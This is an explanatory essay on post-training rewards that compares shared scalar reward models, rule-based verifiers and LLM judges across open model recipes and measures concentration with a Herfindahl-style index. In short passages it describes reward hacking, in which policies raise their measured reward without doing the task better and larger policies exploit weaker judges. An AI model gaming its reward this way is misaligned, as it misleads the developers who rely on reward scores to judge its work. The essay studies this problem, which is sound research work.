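# Are verifiable rewards and LLM judges reducing reliance on shared scalar reward models?

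## What is a shared reward model, and how would we know that reliance on it had fallen?

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's output, so that training can push the language model toward higher-scoring output. Developers use reward models in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. A reward model is shared when several developers train with the same one. This was common in 2023 and 2024 among the makers of open chat models, whose weights anyone can download. Few of them could pay people to compare thousands of answers, so they used one of a handful of public reward models instead. Since then, much of open post-training has moved to other sources of reward, mainly programs that check an answer and general-purpose language models that act as judges.

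Sharing matters because a flaw in a reward model tends to become a flaw in every model trained with it. For instance, many reward models favour long answers. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured the correlation between score and answer length in two public reward models. The average was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for the one they had trained themselves, and even with the less biased of the two, their chat model's answers became markedly longer. If twenty developers use the same reward model with this flaw, they will have twenty wordy chatbots, and comparing the chatbots with each other will not reveal the problem.

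### Post-training in outline

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). In *Lecture 2* of an online course on the subject, Lambert says this stage needs about a million prompts and mostly teaches the model format, meaning how to respond to an instruction in a conversation.

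Supervised fine-tuning needs a good answer to copy, while the later stages need only a way to tell a better answer from a worse one, which the reward provides. From here on, "policy" means the language model in training.

In preference tuning, the data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises the following loss over all the pairs:

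loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the policy from before training, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the policy makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the frozen copy does.

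That formula contains no reward model, and *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) describes DPO as eliminating the need for an explicit one. But someone or something still has to choose the preferred response in each pair before training, and in open projects a reward model often did this.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses during training, receives a score for each, and shifts toward the kind that scored well. Dong and colleagues count four models that the older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), must hold in memory at once: the policy, a critic that predicts future reward, the reward model and a frozen reference copy. They give this as one reason for working with DPO instead. Many recent recipes use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. The advantage of a response is its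 reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Lambert's *Lecture 5* lists removing such groups among the techniques of recent recipes.

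This arithmetic doesn't depend on where the rewards come from, so a developer can replace a reward model with a unit test without changing the rest of the algorithm.

### Where the number comes from

The traditional source is a scalar reward model, a model trained on preference data that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, with no written verdict. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that goes with the lectures, describes the standard construction. The developer starts from an existing language model and adds a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score r. Training then fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

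P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a rater prefers A. The loss for the pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater did choose A, that is about 0.2. If the rater chose B, it is about 1.7, and the training step pushes A's score down and B's up. Adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, since only the gap enters the formula, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own and two reward models' scores are not comparable. (The DPO loss is this same loss, with β times the logarithm of π/π₀ in the place of r.)

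The differences in quality that such a model can detect therefore depend heavily on the language model it started from and on whoever labeled the pairs. Two reward models with different names can share either one.

One of the main alternatives to a reward model is a rule-based verifier, an ordinary program that checks a response against an answer key, tests or stated constraints. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The program extracts the final answer from a marked box in the response and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the program runs the submitted function on inputs with known correct outputs. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024 that Lambert worked on. The original plan was to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards,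 but that name fits poorly when many different programs can pass the same tests and there is no single true answer.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a response and writes a verdict or a score, following instructions in its prompt. A rubric reward is the weighted sum of an LLM judge's verdicts on a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert warns that the clean distinction between learned and verifiable rewards is mostly a teaching device, because current training runs mix several kinds of reward.

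### The baseline of 2023 and 2024

PairRM, a 400-million-parameter model from 2023, is the clearest example of reuse. It compares two responses at a time instead of scoring each alone, so it is a scalar reward model only in a loose sense, but developers used it as one. The company Snorkel used it to rank a Mistral model's own samples for repeated rounds of DPO. The resulting model won 26.4% of comparisons, after a correction for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two answers. Dong and colleagues cite that figure as evidence that a small reward model can give a useful signal where human feedback is too expensive. Meng and colleagues used PairRM to label responses from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The policy wrote five responses to each prompt, PairRM scored them, and the highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected responses in a preference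 pair. As late as January 2025, *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) still used PairRM to rank responses.

A second line of reuse began with FsfairX, a reward model that Dong and colleagues trained on top of Llama 3 8B Instruct and released. They ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts in each. FsfairX ranked the policy's responses to every prompt, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for ordinary DPO on data collected beforehand. The size of this gain, and the fact that FsfairX was free to download, explain much of the demand for it.

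Others soon adopted it. *Magpie* (2024), which introduced a way of generating instruction data from existing chat models, used FsfairX to measure the quality of its responses. It based that choice on *RewardBench* (2024), the first public benchmark for reward models. This is a small documented case of a leaderboard leading developers to the same component. *Magpie* labelled its preference pairs with another public checkpoint, ArmoRM, and Meng and colleagues switched from PairRM to ArmoRM for their strongest model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B. There was a good argument for a scalar model at the time. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, who made ArmoRM, reported in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) that it scored 89.0 on *RewardBench*, against 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as an LLM judge. They proposed their 8-billion-parameter model as a cheaper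 replacement for GPT-4 in many annotation jobs.

Open projects also ran full reinforcement learning against public reward model checkpoints, though this required more hardware. Starling, a 2023 chat model, was released with its reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha. *REBEL* (2024), which proposed a new reinforcement learning algorithm, reused that reward model along with Starling's base model and dataset. The resulting model scored 8.06 on the MT-Bench chat benchmark, compared with 7.43 for the original Starling.

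A reward model that labels a fixed set of pairs is used once, before the policy starts to train, so the policy has no further chance to exploit its mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new responses at every step, and the policy can drift toward whatever the reward model overrates. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing the task better. Repeated rounds of DPO fall somewhere between these two cases. Much of the documented sharing in 2024 was for labelling and ranking, so reliance on shared reward models was widespread but often fairly light.

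We also can't infer proportions from these cases, because none of the papers counted how many chat models relied on each checkpoint. Researchers also copy each other's set-ups on purpose. *REBEL* kept Starling's components to allow a direct comparison, and Meng and colleagues encouraged later work to adopt their settings for the same reason. This makes the research literature look more concentrated than the whole field may have been. Some of the public checkpoints also remain in use. *When Data is the Algorithm* scored preference datasets with FsfairX in November 2025, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* used three public reward models to label pairs for DPO in April 2026, including OpenAssistant's old DeBERTa model, which served as the weak labeller.

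### Four levels of sharing

Counting reward model checkpoints by name would miss most of the sharing in this history. Training runs can share a reward component at four levels, and sharing at one level can change without changing at the others.

Two runs that download the same checkpoint share its weights, but differently named checkpoints can share weights too. Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM from the parameters of the Llama 3 8B reward model that Dong's group had trained. They froze that backbone and trained only a linear layer that predicts 19 separate ratings and a small network that sets how much each rating counts for a given prompt. If the frozen backbone does not represent some property of a response, no layer on top of it can recover that property. The two models still ranked some responses differently. On the harder chat comparisons in *RewardBench*, ArmoRM picked the better response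 76.8% of the time and the original model 65.1%.

FsfairX, ArmoRM and many of their contemporaries are built on the same model family, Meta's Llama 3. Models from one family usually share much of their pretraining data, so they plausibly share blind spots too, even if later training has changed every weight. Experiments are needed to establish how far this holds for judges.

**The same teacher or preference labels.** Reward models with unrelated weights can still depend on the same source through their training data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models that held first and seventh place on the *RewardBench* leaderboard in October 2024. Of the 81,973 preference pairs in their dataset, 59,539 (about 73%) were labelled by ArmoRM, about 17% by humans and the remaining 10% by GPT-4. A developer who switched from ArmoRM to Skywork that autumn to reduce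 dependence on ArmoRM would therefore have gained little. Liu and colleagues also found that ArmoRM often rated responses from the small Llama 3 8B above those from the 70-billion-parameter models, which they attributed to a bias in ArmoRM. To correct for it when selecting pairs, they manually subtracted 0.1 from all scores in one subset and 0.05 in another. They report that the correction worked in practice and that they did not look for the best value. By their account, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also produced more than half of the labels in the earlier collection of about 700,000 pairs assembled by Dong's group.

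**Sharing the same code, tests or answer keys** hardly mattered with scalar reward models, but it is the important level of sharing with verifiable rewards. If a checking script accepts a wrong answer, or an answer key contains one, every policy trained with it can be rewarded for that answer, even if the policies come from unrelated model families and separate companies. Lambert lists six open libraries for reinforcement learning on language models, including veRL, OpenRLHF and Hugging Face's TRL. A training library is not itself a verifier, but if it comes with a default checking function, every run that keeps the default uses the same one.

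### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which many training runs depend on the same few reward components. Economists have a standard measure for the same thing in markets, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and it carries over directly. Write s for the share of recipes that use a given component, square every share, and add up the squares:

C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

C is the chance that two recipes, drawn at random with replacement, depend on the same component. Its inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of components, which is the number of equally popular components that would give the same C.

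Suppose ten recipes from an earlier year use four scalar checkpoints, with shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Then C is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, and the effective number is about 2.4, compared with an actual count of four. Suppose also that ten recipes from a later year use five LLM judges instead of scalar reward models, with two recipes per judge. C is then 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 and the effective number is 5, so by this count the dependence has spread over about twice as many components.

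Suppose, however, that four of the five judges come from one model family. Eight of the later recipes then depend on that family and two on another. If we count by family, C is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the effective number is about 1.5.

This 1.5 counts families and the earlier 2.4 counts checkpoints, so comparing them can't show that concentration has risen. The earlier recipes need a family count too. If their two most popular checkpoints came from one family and the other two from two further families, the shares would be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective number would again be about 1.5. On these invented figures, concentration has halved by component and has not changed by family. If all five judges had been trained on labels from a single teacher model, the later effective number counted by teacher would be 1, the lowest possible. Any claim about whether sharing has fallen therefore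 has to specify the level, such as component, family or teacher.

The example also shows that "less reliance on shared reward models" can mean that scalar reward models supply less of the reward, or that the reward, whatever supplies it, comes from a wider set of components. None of the ten later recipes uses a scalar reward model, and that would still be true if all ten had used the same judge.

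A recipe that scores mathematics with an answer key and conversation with an LLM judge has to count partly toward each method. The split could be based on the number of prompts, the number of training steps or the weight of each reward in the total. These measures can give quite different shares, and published recipes do not always include the figures for any of them. Counting recipes also gives a student project the same weight as a model with millions of users.

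A more basic limit is that the index treats two components as either the same or entirely separate. A developer would most like to know whether they make the same mistakes, and shared ancestry is only a proxy for that. ArmoRM and its parent share a backbone but disagree on a fair number of hard comparisons, while two judges from rival companies might both prefer the longer answer. Shares from published recipes can show where shared failures are likely, but finding out whether they occur requires testing several judges on the same responses and comparing their errors.

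## What do the published recipes of open models use as reward?

In most open releases since late 2024, programs score mathematics, code and explicit formatting constraints, and a language model scores most of the rest, mainly conversation and writing. The recipes differ in which language model they use, who made it, and at what stage its judgments are used. Twelve releases between November 2024 and 2026 show roughly how much these choices overlap.

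### Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tülu 3*. Working at the Allen Institute for AI, they started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then RLVR. The RLVR stage used 29,946 prompts. Half came from the training sets of the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. The other half asked for responses that satisfy explicit constraints, and each type of constraint had its own checking function. A correct response earned a reward of 10, and any other response earned 0.

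The recipe still included a scalar reward model, which the team trained itself, but used it only as the starting point for the critic that PPO needs. Lambert and colleagues found that adding the reward model's scores to the verifiable rewards worsened results on GSM8K and made the averages noisier, and they advise against it.

The recipe that introduced verifiable rewards to open post-training also relied on a single proprietary judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to build preference data for DPO, the stage before RLVR. For each prompt, four models from a varied pool wrote responses, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average was paired with a random lower-rated one as the chosen and rejected responses. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 preference pairs, most of them made this way, which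 is about nine times the number of RLVR prompts. The judged pairs also seem to have contributed more to the result than RLVR did. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, the average benchmark score excluding safety rose from 76.3 to 79.0 with DPO and then to 80.0 with RLVR.

Lambert and colleagues had five judges label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B reached 57.2. Because the scores were so close, the team chose GPT-4o for its ease of use, price and speed. Other developers face the same prices, so many of them may well choose the same judge when judges look interchangeable on benchmarks. The experiment doesn't show whether the five judges made the same mistakes, because two judges can disagree about thousands of individual pairs and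 still produce models with the same average.

### Private reward models

For DeepSeek-V3, released a month after Tülu 3, the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules where a program could check the answer and a reward model elsewhere. It trained that reward model from DeepSeek-V3's own fine-tuned checkpoints. Qwen3 (2025) combined rules with two learned components, both from Alibaba, its developer. The older Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored responses against reference answers, and a scalar reward model trained on human preferences scored responses to prompts that had no reference answer.

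Three other Chinese models released in 2025 used similar rewards. For open-ended prompts, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own responses against rubrics, and Moonshot kept updating this judge with results from tasks that a program could check. MiniMax-M1 used a generative reward model (an LLM judge fine-tuned to supply rewards) for questions without a reference answer and for those where rules could not reliably match responses to the reference answer. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 combined rules, a reward model trained on human preference labels, and scores from a language model with a rubric. Neither MiniMax nor Zhipu named the base model of its judge.

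DeepSeek has since gone further. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company describes giving up scalar reward models altogether. Rules and tests still score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, DeepSeek prepares prompts with rubrics and has the policy act as its own generative reward model, so that one network both writes the responses and judges them. Reinforcement learning trains the judging as well as the writing. By DeepSeek's account this gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, whereas a scalar reward model needs a great many. (Whether a model is a safe judge of its own work is a separate question.)

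DeepSeek's switch from a scalar reward model to a generative one did not reduce reliance on shared reward models, because nobody else was training against DeepSeek's reward model. Among n recipes, a component with a single user has a share of 1/n and adds 1/n² to the concentration index C. This is true of both the old model and the new one, so C is unchanged. The same holds for any laboratory that replaces a private scalar model with its own judge. The laboratory may have good technical reasons for the change, and its policy may be better for it, but the number of developers exposed to the same flaw stays the same.

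However, if a laboratory replaces its private scalar model with a popular judge from another company, concentration goes up even though fewer scalar reward models are in use. To tell whether concentration has gone up or down, we need to know where each judge came from.

### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is the best release for studying reward sources in detail, because the Allen Institute published its data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions: Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both were trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and finally reinforcement learning, which used the following prompts.

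| Domain | Source of the reward | Think prompts | Instruct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit constraints | Checking functions | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) |
| Mathematics | Comparison with a reference answer, using the algebra package SymPy | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) |
| Code | Test cases | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) |
| General chat | LLM judge, Qwen3 32B | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) |
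| Total | | 104,869 | 171,950 |

The judge is Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode turned off. It scores each response between 0 and 1, comparing it with a reference answer where one exists. Ettinger and colleagues say they used this judge for all their runs unless they state otherwise. They mention no other judge for the Instruct run, which follows the Think recipe, so Qwen3 32B very probably scored the responses to those 49,950 prompts too.

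Much of this judging is not fully open-ended, because most of the chat prompts in the Think mix have reference answers. One third are exam questions with objective answers written by experts. Another third come from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data, for which GPT-4.1 rewrote the prompts and extracted reference answers. The rest come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Qwen3 32B probably judged responses to these without a reference answer. The WildChat prompts make up 7% of the Think mix and 11% of the Instruct mix.

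A judge's share of prompts is only a rough guide to its influence on training. The Olmo 3 team drops any group of responses that all received the same reward. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards but seldom with a judge that scores on a continuous scale, so dropping these groups should push the judge's share of the training signal above 20%. However, Olmo 3's version of GRPO subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, which can reduce the judge's influence. Four mathematics responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, while four chat responses that the judge scores at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 have advantages of only +0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1. If the judge's scores bunch together like this, each chat prompt changes the policy less than a mathematics prompt does. We can't tell from the published figures which effect is larger.

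The DPO stage of Olmo 3 Think also depended on Qwen models, but it used them to write the responses and used no judge. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response to each prompt and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's response would generally be better. Ettinger and colleagues call this delta learning because the policy learns from the difference in quality within each pair. In one experiment, further fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses alone lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

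Qwen3 32B supplied the preferred responses for Olmo 3 Think's DPO stage and the chat rewards in the next stage. If its responses have a flaw that it doesn't penalize as a judge, such as confident padding, Olmo 3 Think would learn the flaw in DPO, and the later rewards would be unlikely to correct it. A count of reward models would include Qwen3 32B as a judge but leave out its influence through the preference data.

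The team relied on a single model family because the Tülu 3 method needs a varied pool of models to write the candidate responses, and few open models at the time published their full reasoning. The team trained Olmo 3 Instruct, which doesn't need reasoning traces, on both Qwen pairs and pairs judged by GPT-4.1. In a test on a development model, the Qwen pairs alone gave an average score of 57.6, the best version of the GPT-judged pairs gave 57.4, and the two together gave 60.4. This is decent evidence that two sources of preference can teach a model different things, though these two differ in how the team built the pairs as well as in the model behind them.

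The verifiable part of the mix also depends partly on language models. For the coding prompts from two of the four Think sources, which make up 52% of the total, the team had a language model generate the test cases and kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of them. The team did the same for all 20,000 Instruct coding prompts.

The team's experiments suggest that dropping the judge and keeping only the 80% of the Think mix that rules can score would have hurt chat performance. When they trained only on prompts with explicit constraints, the policy got better at constraints and worse on AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark, while the full mix kept both scores high. They credit the judge with keeping the chat responses well formed. But the final 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 69.7 to 59.8 during reinforcement learning, even though the judge scored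 29% of the prompts.

### From a borrowed base to an in-house judge

NVIDIA trained its own judges for two of its Nemotron models instead of using another company's weights unchanged, but it built both judges on Alibaba's Qwen. For Nemotron 3 Nano (2025), which has 30 billion parameters, it used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 to predict human preference ratings. The resulting generative reward model was nearly eight times the size of the policy. Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) used a generative reward model built on the same Qwen checkpoint.

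*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies had become better at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. Generative reward models that reason before scoring had reduced the problem without solving it. NVIDIA therefore built a new generative reward model for the 550-billion-parameter Ultra, starting from Ultra's own fine-tuned checkpoint and using more training data. StepFun, a Chinese laboratory, had also used its own fine-tuned model as the base of the generative reward model for Step 3.5 Flash (2026).

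NVIDIA chose its judge for its capability, not to spread risk. The same reasoning would lead a small developer to download a judge, because its own fine-tuned model is usually weaker than the best one available. If capability decides the choice, we should expect the largest laboratories to use their own models as judges and everyone else to use a few strong open ones.

NVIDIA has also published the Ultra generative reward model, so it could gain many users later, though it has only one today. Its size will limit how many, because a model with 550 billion parameters is much harder to run than FsfairX, which had 8 billion.

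The new judge is less independent of other companies than it appears, because NVIDIA trained it on top of a model that had already learned from the outputs of many others. That model learned mathematics from DeepSeek-V3.2, code from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and software repairs from MiniMax-M2.5 and a Qwen3 coding model. For the chat data, Zhipu's GLM-5 wrote several responses to each prompt, and an earlier NVIDIA generative reward model picked the best. Any preferences GLM-5 acquired from Zhipu's private reward could therefore have passed to Ultra and its judge. A reward component that only one laboratory uses can still affect other laboratories' models if they train on outputs from a model trained with it. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly these preferences carry over.

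Judges can also select fine-tuning data, though this isn't a reward in the strict sense. To train one of Ultra's specialist models, NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve about 95,000 mathematics problems several times each and had gpt-oss-120b compare the results with reference answers. Only solutions that gpt-oss-120b accepted went into the fine-tuning data, which contained 545,431 of them. If gpt-oss-120b wrongly accepts a certain kind of solution, the specialist learns to produce it, much as it would from a faulty reward.

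### On-policy distillation

DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra both finish training with on-policy distillation, a stage that uses no judge or verifier. Each developer first trains more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, search and conversation, each with its own data and rewards. A single student model then learns to imitate them all. The student writes each response itself, instead of copying a specialist's text as in ordinary distillation, and the relevant specialist computes the probability it would have given each token.

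DeepSeek's loss for this stage is a weighted sum over the teachers:

loss = w₁ · KL( π ‖ π₁ ) + w₂ · KL( π ‖ π₂ ) + … + wₙ · KL( π ‖ πₙ )

Here π is the student, π₁ to πₙ are the teachers, and the weights w set how much each teacher counts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The student comes first in this formula, so the divergence is the average of log π − log πᵢ over text that the student produces. The loss falls as the student produces less text that the teachers give low probability.

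NVIDIA's version turns this into an advantage for every token, which fits the reinforcement learning code it already had:

advantage = log πᵢ(token) − log π(token)

If the student writes a token it gave a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave that token 0.8, the advantage is log(0.8/0.4), or about +0.69, and the student becomes more likely to write that token in that position. If the student gave 0.5 and the teacher 0.1, the advantage is about −1.61. This signal is far denser than a verifier's, which is one number for a response that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. DeepSeek found that estimates based only on the token written at each position were noisy and made training unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, over 100,000 of them, at every position.

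NVIDIA explains its use of distillation by reporting that, in one large run over many kinds of task, each task contributes only a few examples to any batch, and the tasks become harder to balance as more are added. DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model, V3.2, with distillation, and says the new method avoids most of the performance loss that mixed training tends to cause. NVIDIA also found that teachers gave poor guidance when they had started from different fine-tuning data than the student, because the student's responses were unlike the data the teachers had been trained on. A short round of fine-tuning on the teacher's kind of data before distillation helped.

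In distillation, the student still depends indirectly on the judge that trained its teacher. Suppose the teacher is a conversation specialist whose judge overrated long answers. The specialist will then write long answers and assign a low probability to ending a response early. The student gets a negative advantage for stopping early, so it learns to write long answers too, even though no judge or reward model scores its responses in that final stage.

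Training separate specialists could also, in principle, limit the harm from a bad conversation judge, since it would train only the conversation specialist and not, for example, the mathematics one. NVIDIA's recipe provides only part of this separation. Its specialist for instruction following and factuality also trained on human-preference tasks, to keep its responses helpful and well written, and the student's own earlier round of reinforcement learning included chat.

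### Counting the twelve releases

The table lists the learned components that score responses or, for Tülu 3, choose between them for DPO. "None named" means the developer mentions no such component when describing the recipe.

| Release | Rule-based part | Judge and its base model | Scalar reward model | Origin of the learned part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Answers, constraints | GPT-4o, for DPO pairs | Own, only to start the critic | OpenAI |
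| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Answers, code tests | None named | Own, from its own checkpoints | In-house |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Answers, code tests, format | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Own, from human preferences | In-house |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | Answers, code tests | Generative reward model, base not named | None named | Not stated |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Answers, code tests, constraints | Kimi K2 itself, with rubrics | None named | In-house |
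| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Answers, code tests, constraints | Judge with rubrics, base not named | Own, from human preferences | In-house in part, judge not stated |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Answers, code tests, constraints | Qwen3 32B | None named | Alibaba |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | Answers, code tests, constraints, tool results | Generative reward model on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | None named | NVIDIA, on Alibaba's weights |
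| Step 3.5 Flash (2026) | Answers, code tests | Generative reward model on its own fine-tuned model | None named | In-house |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026) | Answers, code tests, constraints | Generative reward model on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | None named | NVIDIA, on Alibaba's weights |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Answers, code tests | DeepSeek-V4 itself, with rubrics | None | In-house |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Answers, code tests, constraints, tool results | Generative reward model on its own fine-tuned model | None named | In-house |

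All twelve recipes use rules for part of the reward. Three (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5) also train the policy against the laboratory's own scalar reward model. None uses PairRM, FsfairX, ArmoRM or any other public scalar checkpoint.

We count one main learned component per release and group components that started from the same weights. We exclude MiniMax-M1 and GLM-4.5 because their judges have no named base, which leaves ten releases. Only the components for Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 started from the same weights, so C = 0.2² + 8 × 0.1² = 0.12, and the effective number of components is about 8.3. By this measure, there is very little concentration.

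Four of the ten releases with named judges (Qwen3, Olmo 3 and the two smaller Nemotron models) depend on Qwen models, two depend on DeepSeek models, and the other four each depend on a family that none of the others use. Grouping by model family doubles C to 0.24 and lowers the effective number to about 4.2. Over all twelve releases, the effective number would be 3.3 if both unnamed judges were Qwen models and 5.5 if each belonged to a new family.

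Most of that variety comes from laboratories that judge with their own models. Only four of the ten releases used a judge, or the base model for one, from another organisation, and three of those four used a Qwen model. For these four, C is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 and the effective number of families is 1.6. This figure bears most directly on sharing, because borrowers inherit flaws they did not create and may not know about. It is also the weakest statistically, because the four releases come from only two organisations, the Allen Institute and NVIDIA, and NVIDIA has since built its own judge.

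The sample also favours well-funded laboratories that publish long technical reports. The Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and Qwen rows all date from 2025. NVIDIA has since compared Ultra with newer models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5, whose rewards may well be different. Counting one component per release is a simplification. For example, Olmo 3 Instruct counts here as a user of Qwen, although GPT-4.1 judged part of its preference data.

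The absence of public scalar checkpoints from the table is also weaker evidence of change over time than it seems. In 2024, the users of PairRM and FsfairX were mostly university groups and small companies tuning 7- or 8-billion-parameter models, while DeepSeek and Alibaba were already training their own reward models. Measuring whether reliance on shared components has fallen among the developers who used them would require counting the recipes that those groups and companies use now.

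## Where are scalar reward models still used, and why?

Some university groups still train against public scalar reward models in 2026. One checkpoint, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, recurs. It is a successor to the Skywork models that were trained mostly on ArmoRM's labels. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used it as the default reward model for experiments at the University of California, Riverside. At Meta, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained against the same checkpoint in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, noting that it led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. *Magpie* had similarly chosen FsfairX from the first RewardBench. The large laboratories that still use a scalar reward model, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, tend to train their own.

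These papers show that scalar reward models are still used, but not how commonly. Aggarwal's group used the Skywork model as a baseline to beat, so counting papers that train against it would mix developers who rely on it with researchers who want to replace it. Download counts on model hubs have the same problem, and also include people who download a model only to test it.

Developers have also traditionally used scalar reward models to rank finished samples, but LLM judges are now more accurate on at least one kind of text, long research reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2026) tested 19 models on sets of two to four such reports of similar length. On pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, the Skywork scalar model picked the better report in 68% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 92%. Over all the tasks, the best scalar model averaged 63.8 and the best LLM judge,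 Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 78.9. Another scalar model, FsfairX, averaged 49.7. The comparison somewhat favours judges, because two other LLM judges produced the reference rankings, and human checkers removed only the cases where they disagreed completely. Even so, a developer selecting the best of several long reports has little reason to use a scalar model.

### Scalar reward models and verifiers on the same policy

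Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately, which published recipes almost never do. They trained copies of the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO, each for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with reference answers from many subjects (mostly scientific), or open-ended chat requests. A rule-based verifier scored the mathematics, and a model-based verifier with 1.5 billion parameters scored the multi-subject questions. The Skywork model could score any response without a reference answer.

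| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | MBPP (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rules | 79.8 | 14.3 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Scalar | 78.8 | 12.5 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed questions | 1.5B verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed questions | Scalar | 78.6 | 11.4 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
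| Half mathematics, half chat | Rules for mathematics, scalar for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 59.6 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Scalar | 78.6 | 12.9 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Scalar | 79.2 | 11.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The policy trained on chat with a scalar reward model solved almost as many MATH500 problems as the one trained on mathematics with rules, although only 4.4% of its prompts were mathematical. It also won twice as many comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The policy trained with rules scored slightly higher on the harder AIME competition problems and had a clearer lead on code. Differences of a point or two mean little, because repeating one of the runs with a different random seed changed the MATH500 score by 2.0 points and the AIME score by 1.5.

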